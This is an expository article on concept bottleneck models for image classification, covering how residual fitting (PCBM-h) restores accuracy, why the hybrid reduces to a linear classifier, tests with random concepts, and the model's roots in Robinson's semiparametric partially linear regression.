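# Residual fitting for interpretable bottleneck models, and its roots in semiparametric statistics

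## What is an interpretable bottleneck, and why does it lose accuracy?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a list of human-readable properties, or concepts, such as "has stripes" or "shows a bone spur", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. A reader can check which concepts the model detected in an image and how much each one counted toward the answer, which an ordinary neural network does not allow. The bottleneck often reduces accuracy because a short list of concepts seldom captures everything useful in an image. One remedy is residual fitting, which freezes the concept model and adds a second, unrestricted predictor to supply what the concepts miss. Statisticians have long studied similar combinations, called semiparametric models.

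### From a photograph to a diagnosis

A standard neural network that classifies close-up photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign first converts the pixels into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of internal features. Its last layer then converts the embedding into a probability of malignancy. The features have no names, so a dermatologist who doubts the prediction cannot check them against the photograph.

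Dermatologists work with named visual patterns. Derm7pt, a public set of lesion images, has expert labels for seven of them, including streaks, the pigment network and the blue-whitish veil. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) converts the labels to numbers: a pigment network scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if typical and 1 if atypical, while a veil scores 0 or 1. A neural network trained to predict all seven scores from the image reached a mean AUC of 0.849. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lesion with the pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen lesion without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted concept scores therefore contain errors.

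The last step combines the scores with weights. With invented numbers, the rule might be:

score = −2 + 1.5 × veil + 1.2 × streaks + 0.8 × pigment network

A lesion with a veil (1), irregular streaks (1) and a typical network (0.5) gets a logit of 1.1. The classifier converts this logit to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−logit), which gives 75%. Each weight is a linear regression coefficient, meaning the change in the logit when one input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. If the dermatologist sees no veil and sets that input to 0, the logit falls by 1.5 to −0.4 and the probability falls to 40%.

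### The original model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the standard design. The design resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training loss that pulls each unit toward its concept label. Every training image needs concept labels as well as a task label, but at test time the model needs only the image.

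The two halves of the model can learn in different ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted ones only at test time. In sequential training, the concept detector comes first, and the label predictor learns from its outputs. Joint training minimises one weighted loss for both halves, so the concept scores can drift from their labels where that helps the task. (Sequential and joint fitting of a residual concern a different pair: the interpretable predictor and its supplement.)

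The bottleneck did not always reduce accuracy. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the sequential and joint models predicted the severity of arthritis with a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an unrestricted network. Radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts left out little of the information needed to predict it. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the unrestricted network misclassified 17.5% of images, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%.

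### Concepts from a trained network

Few datasets have concept labels on every training image. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids the need for them by starting from a trained network, which it leaves unchanged, and finding a direction in its embedding space for each concept. For the blue-whitish veil, the method computes embeddings of images with and without a veil, using 50 pairs in the paper's experiments. A linear support vector machine then finds a flat boundary that separates the two groups. The vector perpendicular to this boundary (its normal vector) points from "no veil" toward "veil" and becomes the concept's direction. The example images can come from another dataset. For a lesion classifier trained on HAM10000, they came from Derm7pt.

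A text description can replace the examples if the embedding comes from a model such as CLIP, which places images and phrases in the same space. The text embedding of "stripes" is then the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil.

Write h for the embedding of an image and vᵢ for the direction of concept i. The method projects h onto each direction to get a concept score:

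cᵢ = ⟨h, vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, so the score grows as h extends further along vᵢ. A sparse linear model then predicts the label from the scores. Training minimises the prediction error plus an elastic-net penalty, α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂², on the weights w. The first term pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a reader has fewer to inspect. In the lesion model, veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks had large weights toward malignancy, while typical networks and regular streaks counted toward benign, as the medical literature suggests.

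Later variants keep this structure. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes most of them as sets of linear directions in embedding space. They differ in whether the directions come from concept labels, banks of examples, text, or features that another algorithm discovered. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) still defines the model as a map from input to embedding to concepts to label, with a final predictor that is usually linear and often sparse.

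The post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare with the original networks as follows:

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (AUC) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC (AUC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 |
| Bird species, CUB (accuracy) | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| Everyday images in 100 classes, CIFAR100 (accuracy) | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 |

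"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" describes the bottleneck as matching the original model on both skin datasets, which is fair for HAM10000 but generous for ISIC. For CIFAR100, the paper suggests that the concepts are too few or too coarse for such fine classes. Using 527 concepts from text descriptions raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600, which fits that explanation.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared several concept models on ISIC2018, a seven-way lesion task. Each model was limited so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score. The black box reached 79.4% accuracy, and the concept models ranged from 35.4% to 72.8%. The best concept model used concepts extracted from the black box itself. Looser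 limits raised every model's accuracy, but some of that gain is leakage. With many concepts, the scores can carry features of the embedding that are unrelated to the concepts' names.

### Missing concepts

Concept incompleteness is the case in which the concepts omit information that the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a classifier that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". In symbols, a concept set is complete when

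I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here Y is the label, X is the input, C is the concepts, and I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. The condition means that once the concepts are known, the input adds almost no information about the label.

An incomplete set of concepts limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose 100 lesions have identical concept scores and 70 of them are malignant. Any function of the concepts, however flexible, makes the same prediction for all 100, so it is right on at most 70.

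Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately produced the effect on AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes with 85 concepts. A linear classifier reached 100% accuracy when given the true values of all 85 concepts, but 76.2% when given only nine. A bottleneck model that had to predict those nine concepts from the images reached 68.2%, while a black box that learned from the images reached 92.5%.

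The last figure also includes the effect of errors in concept detection. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, separated this effect from that of missing concepts by using synthetic pictures of robots, where they knew the rule behind every label. One version of the concept list named six kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had a kind of foot outside the list. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which removes all detection errors, the model was right on 92% of the robots with listed feet and 77% of the others. When the list instead contained the concepts used in the true rule, the figures were 93% and 91%. Better detectors or human corrections can fix a wrong concept score, but they can't add a concept that is missing from the list.

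Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is normal in practice, since concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Alshami and colleagues point out that adding concepts can improve completeness and still make the model harder to interpret. For example, a dermatologist can read a model with eight weights but not one with eight hundred.

### Sufficient concepts, insufficient formula

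A bottleneck can also lose accuracy when its concepts contain everything the task requires, because its linear predictor can only add up their separate contributions. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) illustrates this with the exclusive-or of two concepts, where the label is 1 when exactly one of c₁ and c₂ is present, and 0 otherwise. The two concepts determine the label completely, so I(Y; X | C) = 0.

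Let the linear score be w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b, with a positive score meaning label 1. A correct model must satisfy four conditions:

- neither concept present: b < 0
- only c₁ present: w₁ + b > 0
- only c₂ present: w₂ + b > 0
- both present: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, but the fourth condition requires the opposite. So no choice of weights gets all four cases right, and the best choice gets three.

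A linear score can handle some combinations. For example, c₁ + c₂ − 1.5 is positive only when both concepts are present. The difficulty arises when the effect of one concept depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Adding a product term is enough to handle the exclusive-or, since c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ − 0.5 is positive exactly when one concept is present and the other is absent. A person can still read this formula.

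Debot and Marra's experiments include one dataset for each fault. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the concepts are insufficient for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits, which determine the sum. But predictors that could express only linear functions of the concepts did very badly when penalised for using anything else, while more flexible predictors stayed accurate under the same penalty.

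The AwA2 result is an example of accuracy lost to missing concepts, although its classifier was linear. In AwA2, every image of an animal class has the same concept profile. A linear model with one score per class can always tell distinct profiles apart, because it can rank the classes by the squared distance between the input's concepts and each class profile. The only nonlinear term in that distance is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from imperfect fitting, the fall from 100% to 76.2% must therefore come from classes that share a profile after the concepts were cut.

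### Adding a second part

The two faults call for different repairs. An interaction needs a richer formula in the same concepts. Missing information has to come from somewhere else, and the nearest source is the embedding, which the concept scores only summarise. Residual fitting returns to the embedding and writes the prediction as a sum:

prediction = g(c) + r(h)

Here c is the vector of concept scores and h is the embedding. The interpretable part g is typically the sparse linear model, and the residual part r is a predictor that need not be readable. In classification, the model adds their outputs on the logit scale. (Koh and colleagues use g for their concept detector, a different component.) In the lesion example, g might contribute 1.1 because of the veil and the streaks, and r might contribute −1.6 for reasons the concepts don't capture. The total is −0.5, so the model classifies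 the lesion as benign.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the idea from the statistical literature on semiparametric models. A parametric model has a fixed form with a limited set of numbers to estimate, such as the coefficients of a linear regression. In a nonparametric model, the shape of the function is estimated from the data, subject only to general conditions such as smoothness. A semiparametric model combines a few coefficients that a researcher wants to interpret with an unknown function that models the rest of the relationship.

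Adding the residual r can make the model more accurate while making g a misleading account of its predictions. The network computes the concepts c from h, so r, which also takes h as input, has access to all the information in c as well as information c lacks. It may add a missing concept or an interaction that g cannot express, but it may also repeat or cancel what g has already contributed. A gain in accuracy does not show which of these happened. The coefficient on the veil is still 1.5, but a lesion's total score may no longer rise by 1.5 when a veil appears.

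## How is a residual fitted after the interpretable model is fixed?

The standard procedure comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who call the result a hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model, or PCBM-h. They build a post-hoc bottleneck, freeze every part of it, then train one more linear layer on the embedding. The new layer learns from the task labels and needs no further concept labels.

### The two fits

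The first fit chooses the interpretable part g to minimise

average loss of g(c) + (λ / NK) × [α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²]

Here N is the number of concepts, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the strength of the elastic-net penalty. Dividing by NK stops the penalty from growing just because a task has more weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the first term, which makes g sparse.

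They then freeze g, along with the concept directions and the network that computes the embedding. The second fit chooses the residual part r to minimise

average loss of g(c) + r(h), where r(h) = Rh + s

Only the weights R and the intercepts s change during this fit. The 2022 experiments trained them for ten passes over the data with Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, and an L2 penalty of 0.01 on the weights. An L2 penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero, which is fine here because r does not need to be interpretable.

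The residual r has many more weights than the interpretable model g. For CIFAR-100, the embedding comes from CLIP-ResNet50 and has 1,024 features, so r has 102,400 weights, while g has at most 17,000. The 170 concept directions span at most 170 of the 1,024 dimensions, so at least 854 dimensions have no effect on the concept scores. The residual can use all 1,024, including those that the concepts span.

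Because the second fit doesn't change g, a user can delete r and recover the original bottleneck, with the same weights and predictions. Joint fitting doesn't guarantee this, because g adapts to r and may do badly alone. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for wanting this reversibility in *Post-Hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their add-on models the correlations between concepts in a finished bottleneck, and switching it off restores the finished model's predictions exactly. They point out that a regulator may already have approved that model for medical use, in which case retraining might be prohibited. On CIFAR-100, deleting r lowers accuracy from 0.680 to 0.520.

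Yuksekgonul and colleagues refer to "the semiparametric model literature on fitting residuals" and cite *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, a 2004 textbook by Härdle, Müller, Sperlich and Werwatz. They cite the whole book and don't say which of its estimators PCBM-h corresponds to.

### What the residual part is fitted to

In ordinary regression, a residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. PCBM-h fits residuals in this sense if the loss is the squared error, because

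(y − [g(c) + r(h)])² = ([y − g(c)] − r(h))²

Once g is frozen, y − g(c) is a known number for each training example, so minimising the loss over r means regressing that number on the embedding. If a patient's arthritis has a severity of 3.0 and the concept model predicts 2.2, the target for r is 0.8.

Classification does not allow this subtraction. The label is 0 or 1 while g(c) is a logit, and a logit would have to be infinite to reproduce a label exactly. PCBM-h therefore leaves g(c) inside the formula for the probability and fits r around it. With two classes:

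p = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(c) + r(h)))

Statisticians call g(c) an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1 rather than estimated. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the second fit is a logistic regression of the label on the embedding with g(c) as the offset. The name "residual fitting" is loose because no step computes a residual.

The way r learns keeps part of the original idea. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to r is p − y, the current error in the predicted probability. In the earlier example, g gave a lesion a logit of 1.1 and hence a 75% chance of malignancy. If the lesion is benign, the slope at r = 0 is 0.75, and training lowers r. Once r reaches −1.6, the total logit is −0.5, the probability is 38%, and the slope has halved. A malignant lesion that g puts at 98% starts with a slope of only −0.02. So r learns mainly from examples that g gets wrong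 or leaves uncertain.

### The accuracy results of 2022

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the hybrid on six image tasks. The last column below shows the improvement from adding r divided by the gap between g and the original network.

| Task | Original network | g alone | g + r | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 88% |
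| COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 93% |
| CUB birds (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 92% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 94% |
| ISIC skin lesions (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 76% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of everyday images in ten classes. The COCO-Stuff task was to recognise 20 objects that tend to appear beside particular other objects, such as wine glasses beside dining tables. The networks are old, so the comparison within each row matters more than the scores themselves.

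The two CIFAR rows give the clearest evidence that r restores accuracy, because the gaps there were large and the results barely varied between runs. The ISIC figure is much less certain, because its standard error over ten runs was 0.056, almost as large as the improvement of 0.065. On HAM10000 the whole gap was only 0.016, so the high percentage represents a small change.

Even if a residual recovers the model's score, it may not restore the other benefits of a bottleneck. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) found that when concepts were incomplete, correcting them could make a post-hoc bottleneck less accurate, and that adding a residual did not fix this.

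### When the residual changes a prediction

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether r overrides g. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they grouped images by g's confidence and compared g's predicted class with the hybrid's. The two usually agreed where g was confident. They disagreed mostly where g had low confidence and was often wrong, and the paper reports that every changed prediction fixed a mistake. The hybrid's confidence was also closer to g's on images where g was more confident.

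This is reassuring about accuracy, but much of the pattern would appear with any residual of moderate size. In a two-class problem, a prediction with 60% confidence has a logit of about 0.4, and one with 98% confidence has a logit of about 3.9. A residual contribution of −1 reverses the first prediction but not the second. Likewise, a contribution of +1 raises 60% confidence to 80%, but raises 98% only to about 99%.

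Comparing predicted classes also misses cases where r contributes most of the score for the class that g already predicts. The paper acknowledges that the residual may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient, and leaves ways of limiting r to future work.

### The hybrid is an ordinary linear classifier

The concept scores in a post-hoc bottleneck are projections of the embedding h onto the concept directions vᵢ, so they are linear in h. Let P be the matrix whose rows are the vectors vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖², so that c = Ph. Write W for the frozen concept weights and b for their intercepts. Then

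g(c) = Wc + b = WPh + b

r(h) = Rh + s

g(c) + r(h) = (WP + R)h + (b + s)

The last line is a linear classifier on the embedding, with weights A = WP + R. The second fit can give A any value A* by setting R = A* − WP, and the intercept s can adjust in the same way. So the classifiers that PCBM-h can produce are exactly the linear classifiers on h, whatever the concepts are.

Suppose an embedding has two features and the best linear score is 2h₁ + 3h₂. A sensible concept might give g = 1.5h₁, so r must equal 0.5h₁ + 3h₂. A meaningless concept might give g = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂, so r must equal 1.5h₁ + 3.5h₂. Both hybrids give the same score to every input, so they have the same accuracy.

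Under squared loss with no penalty, fitting the residual on h after freezing g gives the same combined weights on h as an ordinary regression of y on h without the concepts. Let β be the weights from that regression, and let γ be the weights that the frozen g places on h through the concepts. Regressing y − g(c) on h gives β − γ, and adding g back gives β.

For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original network" in the table was itself a linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on the embedding, so the hybrid could have matched it with any list of concepts, even a random one. A high score for g + r is evidence that the embedding is good and that r was trained well, but not that the concepts are good.

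The results of the paper's second experiment, which replaced the 170 labelled concepts with concepts derived from text, agree with the algebra. ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", supplied 206 phrases for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff.

| Task | g alone, labelled concepts | g alone, text concepts | g + r, labelled concepts | g + r, text concepts |
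|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.768 | 0.769 |

On CIFAR-100, the new concepts raised g's accuracy by 0.080 but the hybrid's by only 0.011. On the other two tasks, the hybrid's score changed by 0.003 or less.

The equivalence depends on both g and r being linear in h. Yuksekgonul and colleagues allow g to be a decision tree, and some other bottlenecks pass each concept score through a nonlinear function. Adding a linear r to such a g does not give a linear classifier, and the choice of concepts can then affect the best achievable accuracy. If r is a flexible neural network, the choice again has no effect on that accuracy in practice, because r can approximate the function of h needed to cancel g and replace it.

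### How the training of r can still matter

The concepts can influence the hybrid through the penalty on r and through incomplete training. Since R = A − WP, an L2 penalty on R is a penalty on

‖A − WP‖²

This L2 penalty pulls the hybrid's combined weights toward those of the frozen concept model, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty pulls a classifier's weights toward zero. The hybrid therefore has a better default when the concepts are good.

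A regression on a single feature shows the size of the effect. Let β be the unpenalised weight, γ the weight implied by g, q the average squared value of the feature, and μ the strength of the penalty. The combined weight is

(qβ + μγ) / (q + μ)

Suppose β = 2 and the concepts are poor, with γ = −1. If q = 1 and μ = 0.01, the combined weight is 1.97, so the concepts hardly matter. If the feature's values are ten times smaller, q falls to 0.01, and the same penalty gives a combined weight of 0.5. At this smaller scale, a better concept model with γ = 1.8 would give 1.9. A penalty that looks small can therefore keep the hybrid close to g when the features' values are small. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, because r has had little time to move the combined weights away from those of g.

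On CIFAR-10, the hybrid fell 0.017 short of the original network. Missing concepts cannot explain the shortfall, because r had access to everything the original classifier used. It must come from the penalty, the optimiser or chance. The 85% share in the 2022 table therefore mostly measures how well the second fit worked.

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, 2024) found much larger shortfalls. The study extended the method to sound recordings using the embedding of AudioCLIP, a relative of CLIP that also handles audio, testing concept directions from text and from examples.

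| Sound dataset | Concepts | Original model | g alone | g + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K | text | 0.613 | 0.558 | 0.603 |
| UrbanSound8K | examples | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.462 |
| ESC-50 | text | 0.670 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| ESC-50 | examples | 0.670 | 0.400 | 0.410 |

Only the first row resembles the image results. On ESC-50 with text concepts, r recovered nothing. If the original classifiers were linear in the same embedding, as in most of the image experiments, r could have closed the gap in every row, and its training was at fault. The results also show that a given training run may fall far short of what a hybrid can reach under the equivalence. On UrbanSound8K, the two concept sets led to hybrids that differed by 0.141.

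Midavaine and colleagues generally reproduced the performance claims on the original image tasks, but not the claim that users can improve the model by editing its concept weights.

### Random concepts

Two papers from 2026 tested whether the accuracy of g alone is a guide to the concepts, even if the hybrid's accuracy is not. They gave post-hoc bottlenecks random concepts and added no residual.

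*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used the CLIP text embeddings of random dictionary phrases as concept directions and compared them with an equal number of relevant concepts from ConceptNet. The embedding had 512 features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | ConceptNet concepts | Linear classifier on the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
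| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 91.15 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 68.98 | 77.53 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78 | 71.07 | 75.25 |

On CIFAR-100, choosing relevant concepts instead of random ones raised accuracy by half a percentage point. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with randomly generated directions in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. As they added more of them, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Several published methods for choosing concepts beat random sets of the same size only marginally.

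Random scores work because a linear predictor can undo the scrambling. Suppose the embedding has two features, and two meaningless concepts have the scores

c₁ = h₁ + 2h₂

c₂ = 3h₁ − h₂

Solving these equations gives h₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂) / 7 and h₂ = (3c₁ − c₂) / 7. The best classifier from the earlier example, 2h₁ + 3h₂, therefore equals (11c₁ + c₂) / 7, so a model that can use only the two meaningless scores reproduces it perfectly.

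Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. If the embeddings of real images lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, then m random directions are almost surely enough for a linear predictor to reconstruct the original classifier. Since m can be far smaller than the number of features, a modest number of random concepts may be enough. Real embeddings may instead lie on a curved surface, in which case the number of directions needed still depends mainly on the surface's dimension, but the final predictor may have to be nonlinear.

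These results make it harder to attribute the bottleneck's poor performance on CIFAR-100 to concepts that were too few or too coarse. A longer concept list raises accuracy even when its entries are meaningless, so the improvement from the 527 text concepts does not show that they described the classes better.

The meaning of the concepts does matter on some tasks. With 400 concepts for 200 bird species, Wang and Paschke's random phrases reached 52.23% accuracy, while concepts that a language model wrote for the task reached 65.13%. They ran these comparisons without a sparsity penalty. In a separate test with 60 random concepts on CIFAR-10, a stronger penalty generally lowered accuracy because it left the predictor fewer scores to combine. A short or sparse list therefore makes the accuracy of g more informative. It does not do the same for the accuracy of the hybrid, because r can reach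 the best linear classifier even if g uses a single meaningless concept.

A more direct test is to check whether the concept predictions are correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. They learned concept directions from images that looked quite different from those in the task. The concept predictions were 98% accurate on images of that kind and 77% accurate on the task images. A final predictor trained on the resulting scores still classified every task image correctly, but when they replaced it with the true rule linking concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained predictor therefore relied on patterns in the scores that had little to do with the concepts the scores were named after.

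Wang and Paschke propose a model that arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts, so no single step has enough scores to reconstruct the embedding. On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.59% accuracy with relevant concepts and 76.46% with random ones, a far wider gap than in the ordinary bottleneck. Adding r(h) to the tree's output would remove this protection, because r takes the whole embedding as input.

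## How can a linear effect be estimated beside an unknown function?

The hybrid g(c) + r(h) has the same form as the partially linear model, which statisticians and economists have studied since the 1980s:

Y = Xβ + θ(Z) + U

Here Y is the outcome and X is a variable with a linear effect of size β. (In the definition of completeness, X meant an image.) Z is a set of other variables that affect Y through an unknown function θ, and U is random error that averages zero whatever the values of X and Z. In a hybrid concept model, the concept scores take the place of X and the embedding that of Z. Much of the statistical work aims to estimate β accurately without knowing θ.

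### Electricity and temperature

Engle, Granger and colleagues (1986) made early use of the model in *Semiparametric Estimates of the Relation Between Weather and Electricity Sales*. Households use more electricity for heating in cold weather and for cooling in hot weather, so a graph of sales against temperature is high at both ends, but its exact shape was unknown. Sales also depend on price, income and the time of year.

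*Partially Linear Models* (Härdle, Liang and Gao, 2000) describes the 1986 model, which Engle and colleagues fitted to monthly data from four cities. The model had linear terms for price, income and 11 month indicators, plus a smooth function of temperature. Engle and colleagues estimated this function with a smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty on sharp bends. They compared the spline with simpler treatments of the weather, such as heating and cooling degree days, which measure how far the temperature falls below or rises above a threshold.

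A made-up example shows how handling temperature poorly can distort the estimated effect of price. Suppose that each extra unit of price lowers sales by 2, that θ is 30 in cold months, 20 in mild months and 46 in hot months, and that there is no random error.

| Weather | Price | Sales | Price minus its average for that weather | Sales minus their average for that weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 4 | 22 | −1 | +2 |
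| Cold | 6 | 18 | +1 | −2 |
| Mild | 3 | 14 | −1 | +2 |
| Mild | 5 | 10 | +1 | −2 |
| Hot | 8 | 30 | −1 | +2 |
| Hot | 10 | 26 | +1 | −2 |

An ordinary regression of sales on price gives a coefficient of +2, as if higher prices made people buy more. Price and demand were both highest in the hot months, so the price coefficient includes the effect of the heat. Adding a straight-line term for temperature doesn't help. With cold, mild and hot coded as −1, 0 and 1, the temperature coefficient is exactly zero and the price coefficient stays at +2, because no straight line is high at both ends and low in the middle.

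The last two columns compare months with the same weather. Whenever the price was one unit above its average for that weather, sales were two units below their average, which gives the correct coefficient of −2.

### Robinson's double residuals

Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, developed this comparison into a general method. The first step is to average both sides of the model at a given value of Z, an operation written E[ · | Z]. The error averages zero, and θ(Z) is a fixed number once Z is known, so

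E[Y|Z] = E[X|Z]β + θ(Z)

The second step subtracts this equation from the original model:

Y − E[Y|Z] = (X − E[X|Z])β + U

The unknown function has cancelled. What remains is a linear regression, without an intercept, of the part of Y that Z cannot predict on the part of X that Z cannot predict. Write Ỹ and X̃ for these two residuals. With a single X variable, the estimate is

β̂ = ΣX̃Ỹ / ΣX̃²

In the electricity example, the numerator is −12 and the denominator is 6, so β̂ = −2.

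In practice, a researcher has to estimate E[Y|Z] and E[X|Z]. Both are ordinary prediction problems that involve only observed variables, so the researcher doesn't need to know β or θ. Robinson used kernel regression, which predicts the value at each point by a weighted average of nearby observations. A number called the bandwidth sets how far "nearby" extends. Robinson also dropped observations where the data were too sparse for a reliable average. Once β̂ is available, the researcher can estimate θ(Z) as E[Y|Z] − E[X|Z]β̂. For the cold months, this is 20 − 5 × (−2), or 30.

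The method must adjust X as well as Y. Regressing the adjusted sales on the unadjusted price gives −0.35 instead of −2. The unadjusted price still varies widely between seasons, while the adjusted sales no longer do, so most of the variation in price appears to have no effect on sales.

### The linear version

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is an exact counterpart of this method for ordinary regression. A researcher can regress Y on X and Z together, with Z entering linearly. Alternatively, the researcher can regress Y on Z, regress X on Z, and then regress the Y residuals on the X residuals. Both procedures give the same coefficient on X in every dataset, not just on average.

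To see why, write the joint fit as

Y = Xb + Zc + e

where Z includes the intercept. Least squares makes the errors e uncorrelated with both X and Z. Now remove from each term whatever Z explains linearly. The term Zc disappears, e stays as it was, and X and Y become residuals:

Ỹ = X̃b + e

Since e is also uncorrelated with X̃, the same b is the least-squares coefficient for this shorter equation.

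Statisticians call this procedure partialling out. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes its value in the linear case as mainly conceptual, since the joint regression gives the same number. It becomes useful in practice when Z has a complicated effect. Robinson's estimator replaces the two linear predictions with flexible ones and leaves the last step unchanged. In the electricity example, linear partialling out gives +2, while partialling out the averages for each kind of weather gives −2.

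### When the data determine β

The last step needs some variation in X̃. Robinson's identification condition for a single X variable is

E[(X − E[X|Z])²] > 0

This condition means that X must still vary once Z is known. With several X variables, Z also must not perfectly predict any weighted combination of them.

Suppose the condition fails, so that X = η(Z) for some function η. Then for any number k,

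Xβ + θ(Z) = X(β + k) + [θ(Z) − kη(Z)]

Both sides give the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish one coefficient from another. If the price had always been 5 in cold months, 4 in mild months and 9 in hot months, average sales would have been 20, 12 and 28. A price effect of −2 would fit these figures with θ equal to 30, 20 and 46, but a price effect of zero would fit them equally well with θ equal to 20, 12 and 28. More data of the same kind would not show which effect is correct.

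For the same reason, the model has no separate intercept. The residual of a constant is always zero, and θ can absorb any constant α without changing a prediction. A restriction, such as requiring θ to average zero, can make the intercept identifiable.

Robinson stresses that the cause is that θ is unrestricted, not the method of estimation. A regression could separate the effect of X = Z² from that of Z if Z entered only linearly, but it cannot do so with an unrestricted θ, which may contain any multiple of Z².

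The condition rules out only the case where Z determines X. X may determine Z, as when Z = X². The sign of X is then still unknown given Z, and β is identifiable as long as X takes both positive and negative values. A concept model has the harmful dependence, because the network computes the concept scores X from the embedding Z.

The condition also clarifies what β means. Robinson describes β as the coefficient on the "surprise" component of X, the part that Z does not predict. Interpreting β as the causal effect of X requires the further assumption that nothing outside Z affects both X and Y. In the electricity example, this assumption would fail if suppliers raised prices when demand was high for reasons unrelated to the weather.

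### Learning β faster than θ

An estimate is root-n consistent if its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so a hundred times more data makes the error ten times smaller. Coefficient estimates in a correctly specified linear regression converge at this rate.

An unknown function takes more data to estimate, because the estimate at each point uses only the observations near it. As the amount of data grows, this neighbourhood has to shrink, or averaging over it will blur the curve. For a function that is twice differentiable and has no other special structure, the best possible error shrinks like n^(−2/(4+q)), where q is the number of variables in Z. A hundred times more data reduces this error by a factor of 6.3 with one variable, but only 1.9 with ten.

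Robinson proved that β̂ can be root-n consistent even though it depends on estimated functions that converge more slowly. One reason is that the final regression pools all the observations, so random errors in the local averages largely cancel. Another is that systematic errors affect β̂ mainly through the error in predicting X from Z multiplied by the error in estimating θ, and when both errors are small, their product is much smaller than either.

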